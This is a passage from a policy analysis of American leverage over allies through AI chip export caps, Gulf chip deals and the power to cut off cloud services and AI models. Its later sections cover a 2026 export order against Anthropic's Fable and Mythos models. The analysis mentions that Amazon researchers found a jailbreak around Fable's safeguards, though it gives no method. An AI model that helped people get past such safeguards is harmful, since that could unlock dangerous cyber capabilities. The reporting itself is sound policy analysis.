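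A second-tier government could also double its national cap, to about 100,000 chips, by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. This is close to Belfield's proposal to reward regulation with supply. Each government could read in advance what Washington wanted and how many more chips it would get in return. But the offer was attractive only if the ordinary cap limited a country's plans, and for many countries it did not, because few of them had any prospect of filling a data centre with 50,000 advanced chips by 2027.

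On the day the rule came out, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Oracle's Ken Glueck wrote that it would be among the most destructive measures ever to hit the American technology industry. Oracle was planning a large expansion in Malaysia, which the 7 percent limit could have hindered. Both companies warned that customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

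Other companies wanted the rule changed rather than repealed. Microsoft accepted the security standards but asked the new administration to remove the quantity limits for second-tier countries. Anthropic supported the rule and suggested making parts of it stricter.

Partners in the second tier resented their ranking as much as the caps on chips. The first tier included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although goods and data move freely among them. The European Commission complained that the union as a whole should be able to buy American chips. Poland hosts thousands of American troops and buys many American weapons, yet it had the same default cap as countries with no security ties to Washington.

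BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The companies had said much the same, and their campaign may well have helped. But Trump had other reasons to drop the rule. His predecessor had written it, and half a million chips a year for the Emirates, under the agreement that came out of Trump's Gulf trip that week, would have been very difficult to fit within its caps. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on that trip when BIS made the announcement.

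At that point, BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement for most countries but left it in the regulations until November 2026. For a year and a half, officials could have revived licensing for Poland or Switzerland with an announcement. There is no public sign that anyone threatened to do so.

### The draft of 2026

The Trump administration had promised a simpler replacement for Biden's rule. By early March 2026, Commerce officials had drafted one that would have required American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Biden's rule had largely exempted close allies, but under the draft, exports to companies in Britain and Japan would also have needed a licence.

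The demands would have grown with the size of the order. Press accounts of the draft described a fairly simple review for up to about 1,000 chips and closer scrutiny above that. For 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring the buyer's government to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees (Freifeld 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*). This would have made something like the Emirati bargain a general policy.

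Such a demand would have burdened partners very unevenly. Abu Dhabi's state funds already look for American investments, so having to buy more is a small burden for them. Most European governments have no comparable fund and would have had to borrow, raise taxes or press their pension funds to finance data centres in Texas while their own companies complained of a lack of computing power.

The draft's licence requirement for every country would have let officials delay any of Nvidia's exports. But each foreign government that financed an American data centre would also have needed chips for it, so Nvidia could have sold one set abroad and another in the United States. The extra demand would have mattered less during a shortage, because Nvidia could already sell every chip TSMC made for it.

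The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March. The government's notice gave no reason. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an administration official described the discussions as preliminary. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine American dominance in AI with national security.

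That is the only explanation from anyone with relevant experience, and it comes from someone who had left the government. A week before the withdrawal, the Commerce Department had promised not to repeat Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, but people who had seen the draft thought it looked burdensome too. Chip companies had reason to lobby against the draft, and some probably did. No published evidence shows that they caused the withdrawal, and the administration was divided, so it may not have needed much persuading.

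In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis. The November rule on remote access introduced licences for five more countries, but mainly to keep computing power from China. John Moolenaar welcomed it because the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The rule does not offer Malaysia or Thailand more chips in return for investment.

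Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other countries in the Gulf and elsewhere. If so, each partner will have to negotiate its own terms, and American officials can ask for whatever it can offer, such as money, military help or weaker ties with China. But a government that has not yet negotiated cannot look up what it would receive, and it may reasonably doubt that good behaviour alone would earn it the same terms as the Emirates.

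### The American AI Exports Program

Washington can use caps and licences to refuse chips, but it has also tried to offer them. Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to promote "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and servers with cloud services, AI models, security and applications. A country that wants AI for its hospitals or tax office could buy the whole system from a group of American companies instead of assembling it from separate suppliers.

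Companies form the groups, design the packages and name the countries they hope to sell to. The government then chooses which packages to support. It can offer diplomatic help and federal finance, including loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Exporters must still follow export controls.

The Export-Import Bank can also lend for these packages, which could restore some of the leverage that Washington had over South Korea in 1975. That leverage would be greatest over poorer countries, because the Gulf states, which have placed the largest orders, can pay without loans.

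The order does not give the government any chips or move a foreign customer up Nvidia's queue. The companies also decide which countries to approach. If none of them expects to profit in Kenya, American diplomats have no package to offer the Kenyan government, however useful its cooperation might be.

By December 2026 there was little public evidence that the programme had changed which partners received chips. The largest known deals were made outside it. Trump made the Emirati agreement two months before he signed the order, and BIS approved the chips for G42 and Humain through ordinary licensing. Large data centres take years to plan and finance, so this does not mean the programme had failed. But a partner deciding in 2026 whether to give up Chinese equipment had no example yet of another country that had done so and been rewarded through the programme.

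### Who was buying whom?

The 2024 deal with G42 comes closest to coercion. American officials controlled chips that the company badly wanted, G42 risked losing access to them, and it gave up Huawei as a supplier, which it presumably would not have done otherwise. The change served American security but hurt G42, because replacing working equipment is expensive and Huawei had been a useful second source. The case for calling the deal coercion would be stronger if there were a public record of an explicit threat.

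Private ownership seems to have helped here. The US government made the threat, and Microsoft, whose interests happened to match Washington's, provided much of the reward. Washington did not have to override a US company that stood to lose revenue, because the main loser, Huawei, was Chinese.

The 2025 agreement looks more like a purchase. Lutnick used a form of coercion by withholding licences until the Emirates acted, but he demanded investment, which an investor normally expects to recover with a profit. If the Emirates wanted to own American data centres anyway, its cost of complying (C in the earlier model) was close to zero, and even a weak threat would have been enough. We can therefore infer very little from its compliance about how it would respond to a demand that harmed its interests.

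A better test would have been to ask the Emirates for something they did not want to do, such as ending their remaining business with Chinese technology companies. Washington could have asked for more in 2025, when it raised the planned allocation fivefold. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was then offering customers in the Emirates only a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China. Some American officials took this as proof that the Emirates had no serious alternative, but Sacks argued that refusing chips would drive the Gulf towards China. The administration sided with Sacks on the quantity, and his critics inside the government thought it had wasted a strong bargaining position.

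The Emirates may have used its money to win over Washington and the companies. Its investments gave important Americans a stake in its success. OpenAI would rent computing power in Abu Dhabi and had MGX as an investor, Microsoft owned part of G42, and Nvidia was selling to all of them. South Korea had no such ties in 1975, when it was asking for credit. The shift in policy from slow licences in 2024 to no licence requirement for favoured buyers in 2026 also suggests that the Emirates' money had an influence.

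Still, money alone was not enough. The Emirates' trillion-dollar pledge of March 2025 did not stop Lutnick from holding up chips that summer, and Saudi Arabia, which made a pledge of similar size, did not receive the Emirates' status in July 2026. The most visible difference between the two countries is the Emirates' help against Iran, which the Commerce Department cited. The Emirates probably succeeded because they had capital, military usefulness and access to the president, and few other partners have all three.

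The April 2027 deadline will test how much leverage BIS still has over G42 and Core42. If they have not become American companies by then, BIS can let their approvals lapse, which would also interrupt work on a data centre for OpenAI. It could instead extend the deadline or accept a change of headquarters that leaves the same people in charge. G42 has good reason to expect one of these more lenient outcomes, so it will probably do as little as it thinks BIS will accept.

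## Cutting off cloud services and AI models

If the United States banned chip sales, a German hospital would keep the chips it already owned. But if it rented its computing from Amazon, Amazon could close the hospital's account in minutes.

Most of the strongest AI models also reach customers as a service. The developer keeps the model's weights on servers it controls, and customers send prompts and receive answers over the internet, so they have no copy of the model to run when access ends. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights can stay in the United States while people all over the world use the model.

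A customer cannot stockpile a service the way electricity companies stockpiled enriched uranium in the 1970s. A cloud customer can keep copies of its own data and software, but it needs somewhere else to run them.

The damage from a cutoff depends on how quickly the customer can find a substitute. A programmer who loses one AI model can usually switch to another company's the same day, perhaps with worse results. A ministry that keeps its email, files and staff accounts with Microsoft might need years to move. If the US government cut a country off from every American provider at once, even the programmer would have trouble finding a model as good.

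### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. Most European allies of the United States belong to it, but the United States does not. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order accusing the court of "illegal and unfounded actions" against the United States and Israel, and imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to Techzine, the Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account.

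Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. This is consistent with the claim that Khan lost his account, but it doesn't establish who closed it.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave British MPs a more definite answer in February 2026. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him saying that the ICC had made the decision, just as Parliament's own digital service decides whether an MP's email works. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its account of its dealings with the court and asked to correct the record. The company still maintained that the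 ICC decided which of its staff had access.

It may not matter much who closed the account. Sanctions of this kind forbid American companies from providing services to the person named, so Microsoft risked penalties as long as Khan was a user. If the court did disconnect him, it was presumably because Microsoft could not lawfully keep serving him. One of the MPs, Charlie Maynard, told Milward that the US government had "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else".

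One official's email account is weak evidence about what Washington would do to a government. The French AI and Digital Council gives a broader example. In October 2019, after an order from Trump, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela, including the ability to open PDF documents. But Venezuela was a US adversary, and the council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

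### What Microsoft promised Europe

On 30 April 2025, shortly before the Associated Press report, Microsoft (2025) promised its European customers that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order by every legal means available, including in court. It said it would make this commitment legally binding by writing it into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

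Microsoft also planned for the possibility of losing in court. It would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partner companies the right to use them if a court required Microsoft to suspend services. Its president, Brad Smith, said these arrangements would apply "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune. In France and Germany, local companies were already setting up separate clouds, Bleu and Delos, to run Microsoft's software under national control.

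Microsoft has good reason to keep the promise. It expected to operate in more than 200 European data centres. It cannot move them, and European courts and governments have power over them. Nvidia risks much less property in Europe when it sells chips there. Milward also told the MPs that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long.

However, Microsoft would have to obey a valid order whatever its contracts said, and a customer could hold it only to what it had promised, such as challenging the order in court. Even if Microsoft sued, it would face penalties for continuing the service unless a judge suspended the order. Export controls are especially hard to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review of federal agencies. Microsoft would probably have to argue that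 officials had exceeded the powers Congress gave them or had violated the Constitution.

A separate dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how uncertain a lawsuit can be. In early 2026, after the two disagreed about military use of Claude, the government labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. It ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked these measures, according to Fortune (2026). She called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

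In a related case, an appeals court in Washington refused to immediately pause the US government's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the military's need to manage its own AI supply during a war. A court could reason the same way if the president cited security grounds for an order cutting off cloud services, and a European ministry might lose its service while the case went on.

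The Swiss copies would be rather like a fuel reserve for European companies, which could keep the code and run it on machines already in Europe, though it would become less secure without Microsoft's updates. But American export rules can apply to American software abroad, so a European company that used the code might risk penalties of its own. Microsoft also described the arrangement as a response to a court ruling, but an agency can order a suspension before any court has heard the case.

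### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company considered the underlying model better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It therefore gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could strengthen their defences. It offered Fable to the public, with safeguards to block dangerous requests.

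Researchers at Amazon soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to Reddie. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money from the restriction that its information led to.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Under the letter, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

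The term "foreign person" covered organisations incorporated abroad and anyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident. A British ministry needed a licence, and so did a French engineer working for Anthropic in California on a temporary visa.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. That evening it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. It also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC. Customers abroad could still use Anthropic's older models.

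This was an "is informed" letter, like those BIS had sent Nvidia about chips. It cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

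Neither ground was the power over weapons of mass destruction, which Just Security had thought most likely before the letter became public. The second ground also fits the order poorly. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation covers a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from every country.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

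Farrell and Newman found in 2019 that the US government had no domestic means of forcing American internet companies to cut off another country. The June order would give it one only if an AI model's answer counts as an export.

American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer who shows secret chip designs to a Chinese colleague in Texas has exported them to China. But a person who uses Fable never sees its weights, design or source code, so it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has released.

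In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that giving foreigners remote access to cloud software was not an export if the foreigners received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls. The law firm Mayer Brown infers that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control remote access.

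The government's best argument may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access to the model begins to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover a finished program, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

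In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes another legal argument the government could use. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would justify controls on some answers, but to ban all foreign use, officials would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but unsettled.

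On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government therefore never had to defend its interpretation to a final judgment, and a provider that receives a similar order will face the same uncertainty.

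### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. HSF Kramer suggests cooperation may bring faster results than litigation. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and a long lawsuit would have left its best models unavailable in the meantime.

The Commerce Department first eased the restriction on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos without a licence to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Fable stayed under the original restriction.

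Anthropic described the named organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Japanese engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos, but a Japanese electricity company could not. A security treaty with the United States did not affect who got access first.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable was available again worldwide the next day.

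Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's other offers. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised to expand the government's access to its most capable models before release and to provide staff and computing power for joint testing and research. It was still discussing when the wider group of Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could have Mythos.

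Anthropic made all of these concessions. The government used its export powers to change an American company's behaviour, and foreign customers lost service while the two sides negotiated. OpenAI faced a milder intervention that month, when it initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations at the government's request.

### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the order as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could unlock something close to a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

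The danger was at least plausible, since Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that Lutnick's letter mentioned this risk. If officials believed a hostile intelligence service could gain access to those abilities through Fable, they had reason to act before holding hearings or writing a detailed rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, though he wanted independent assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

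Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the jailbreak as narrow and the weaknesses it revealed as minor and already known. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses. The company ran these tests itself, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check. It also reported that government testers considered Fable's safeguards extremely strong.

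The order was also badly suited to the danger because an export control can stop foreigners from using an unsafe product but cannot fix the product or withdraw it at home. Americans could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to identify them, even though an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could.

Critics also objected to the secrecy. Just Security argued that the government should explain what threat it was addressing and what would remove it, partly because some people suspected officials of singling out Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by publicly celebrating the restriction. The security concern may still have been real, but the secrecy and suspicion left foreign governments unable to tell whether the order was about cybersecurity, foreigners or one company.

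### Macron, Carney and the other G7 leaders

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already drawn a lesson from the order: "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He thought countries would be at fault if they accepted their dependence and failed to find other suppliers, but he did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

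French President Emmanuel Macron was more critical. He welcomed American recognition that advanced models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's*). That loss of future sales is F in the earlier model.

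Silicon Canals reported that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, joined Macron in asking what would happen to an economy that relied on models a foreign government could switch off. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". But European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, and argued that Europe's use of the best models was in both sides' interest.

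The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Macron expected progress within weeks. The scheme would make access more predictable, but it could make coercion easier, because Washington could demand something in return for a place on the list and threaten to remove a country that misbehaved.

### A cut-off without a demand

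Anthropic's private ownership did not protect foreign users from the order. The company disagreed with it and had a great deal of money at stake, but still complied within hours. An American company can comply with such an order before contesting it, so partners cannot count on it to resist on their behalf.

But Washington demanded nothing from any partner, so this was denial, not coercion. Japan could not have kept its access by changing a policy, because the order treated Japanese and Chinese citizens the same. In the earlier model, p equalled q. A partner would have lost its supply whether or not it gave way, so a threat would have had no force.

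By showing that officials would shut down a leading American product at short notice, the episode may still have made later threats more believable, though how much more is uncertain. The administration was already feuding with Anthropic and might hesitate to do the same to Microsoft, whose services support hospitals, banks and ministries as well as programmers. It also backed down in 18 days, after concessions from Anthropic and criticism from the industry.

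The order harmed Americans partly because it targeted all foreigners, including those in the United States. A company that cannot tell which of its Chicago customers are French citizens can usually identify customers in Paris by their billing addresses and internet connections. An order to cut off one country would therefore be easier to obey than one to cut off all foreigners, although some users would disguise their location. It would also spare most American customers, giving them less reason to complain.

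Companies may also get better at checking nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it could collect users' citizenship information. This would help it obey a future order without disconnecting everyone, but it would also make it easier for Washington to cut off a single partner.

### Looking for another supplier

Macron said in June that France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, but Newsday's report gives no amount. Carney linked the order to Canada's wider effort to depend less on the United States, which includes a goal of doubling its exports to other countries within ten years. He gave no AI budget in those remarks.

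The European Union already had larger plans before the order. Early in 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. Earlier in June 2026 it proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. The order gave supporters of these plans a vivid example to cite.

Meanwhile, partners were becoming more dependent on American companies in other ways. Milward told the British MPs that Microsoft had recently committed about £23 billion to the United Kingdom. In 2025 the company also planned to expand its European data centre capacity by 40 percent over two years. Governments that worry about a cut-off also want the investment, and European alternatives remain much smaller.

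A partner could protect itself more cheaply with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. As Reddie points out, nobody can practically contain such a model once it is public. A ministry with its own copy could keep using it after an order like the one in June, much as it could keep using a chip it owned. But the model might be less capable than the best American ones, and the ministry would still need chips to run it. Most partners would buy those chips from Nvidia or another American designer, so Washington could still restrict future purchases.
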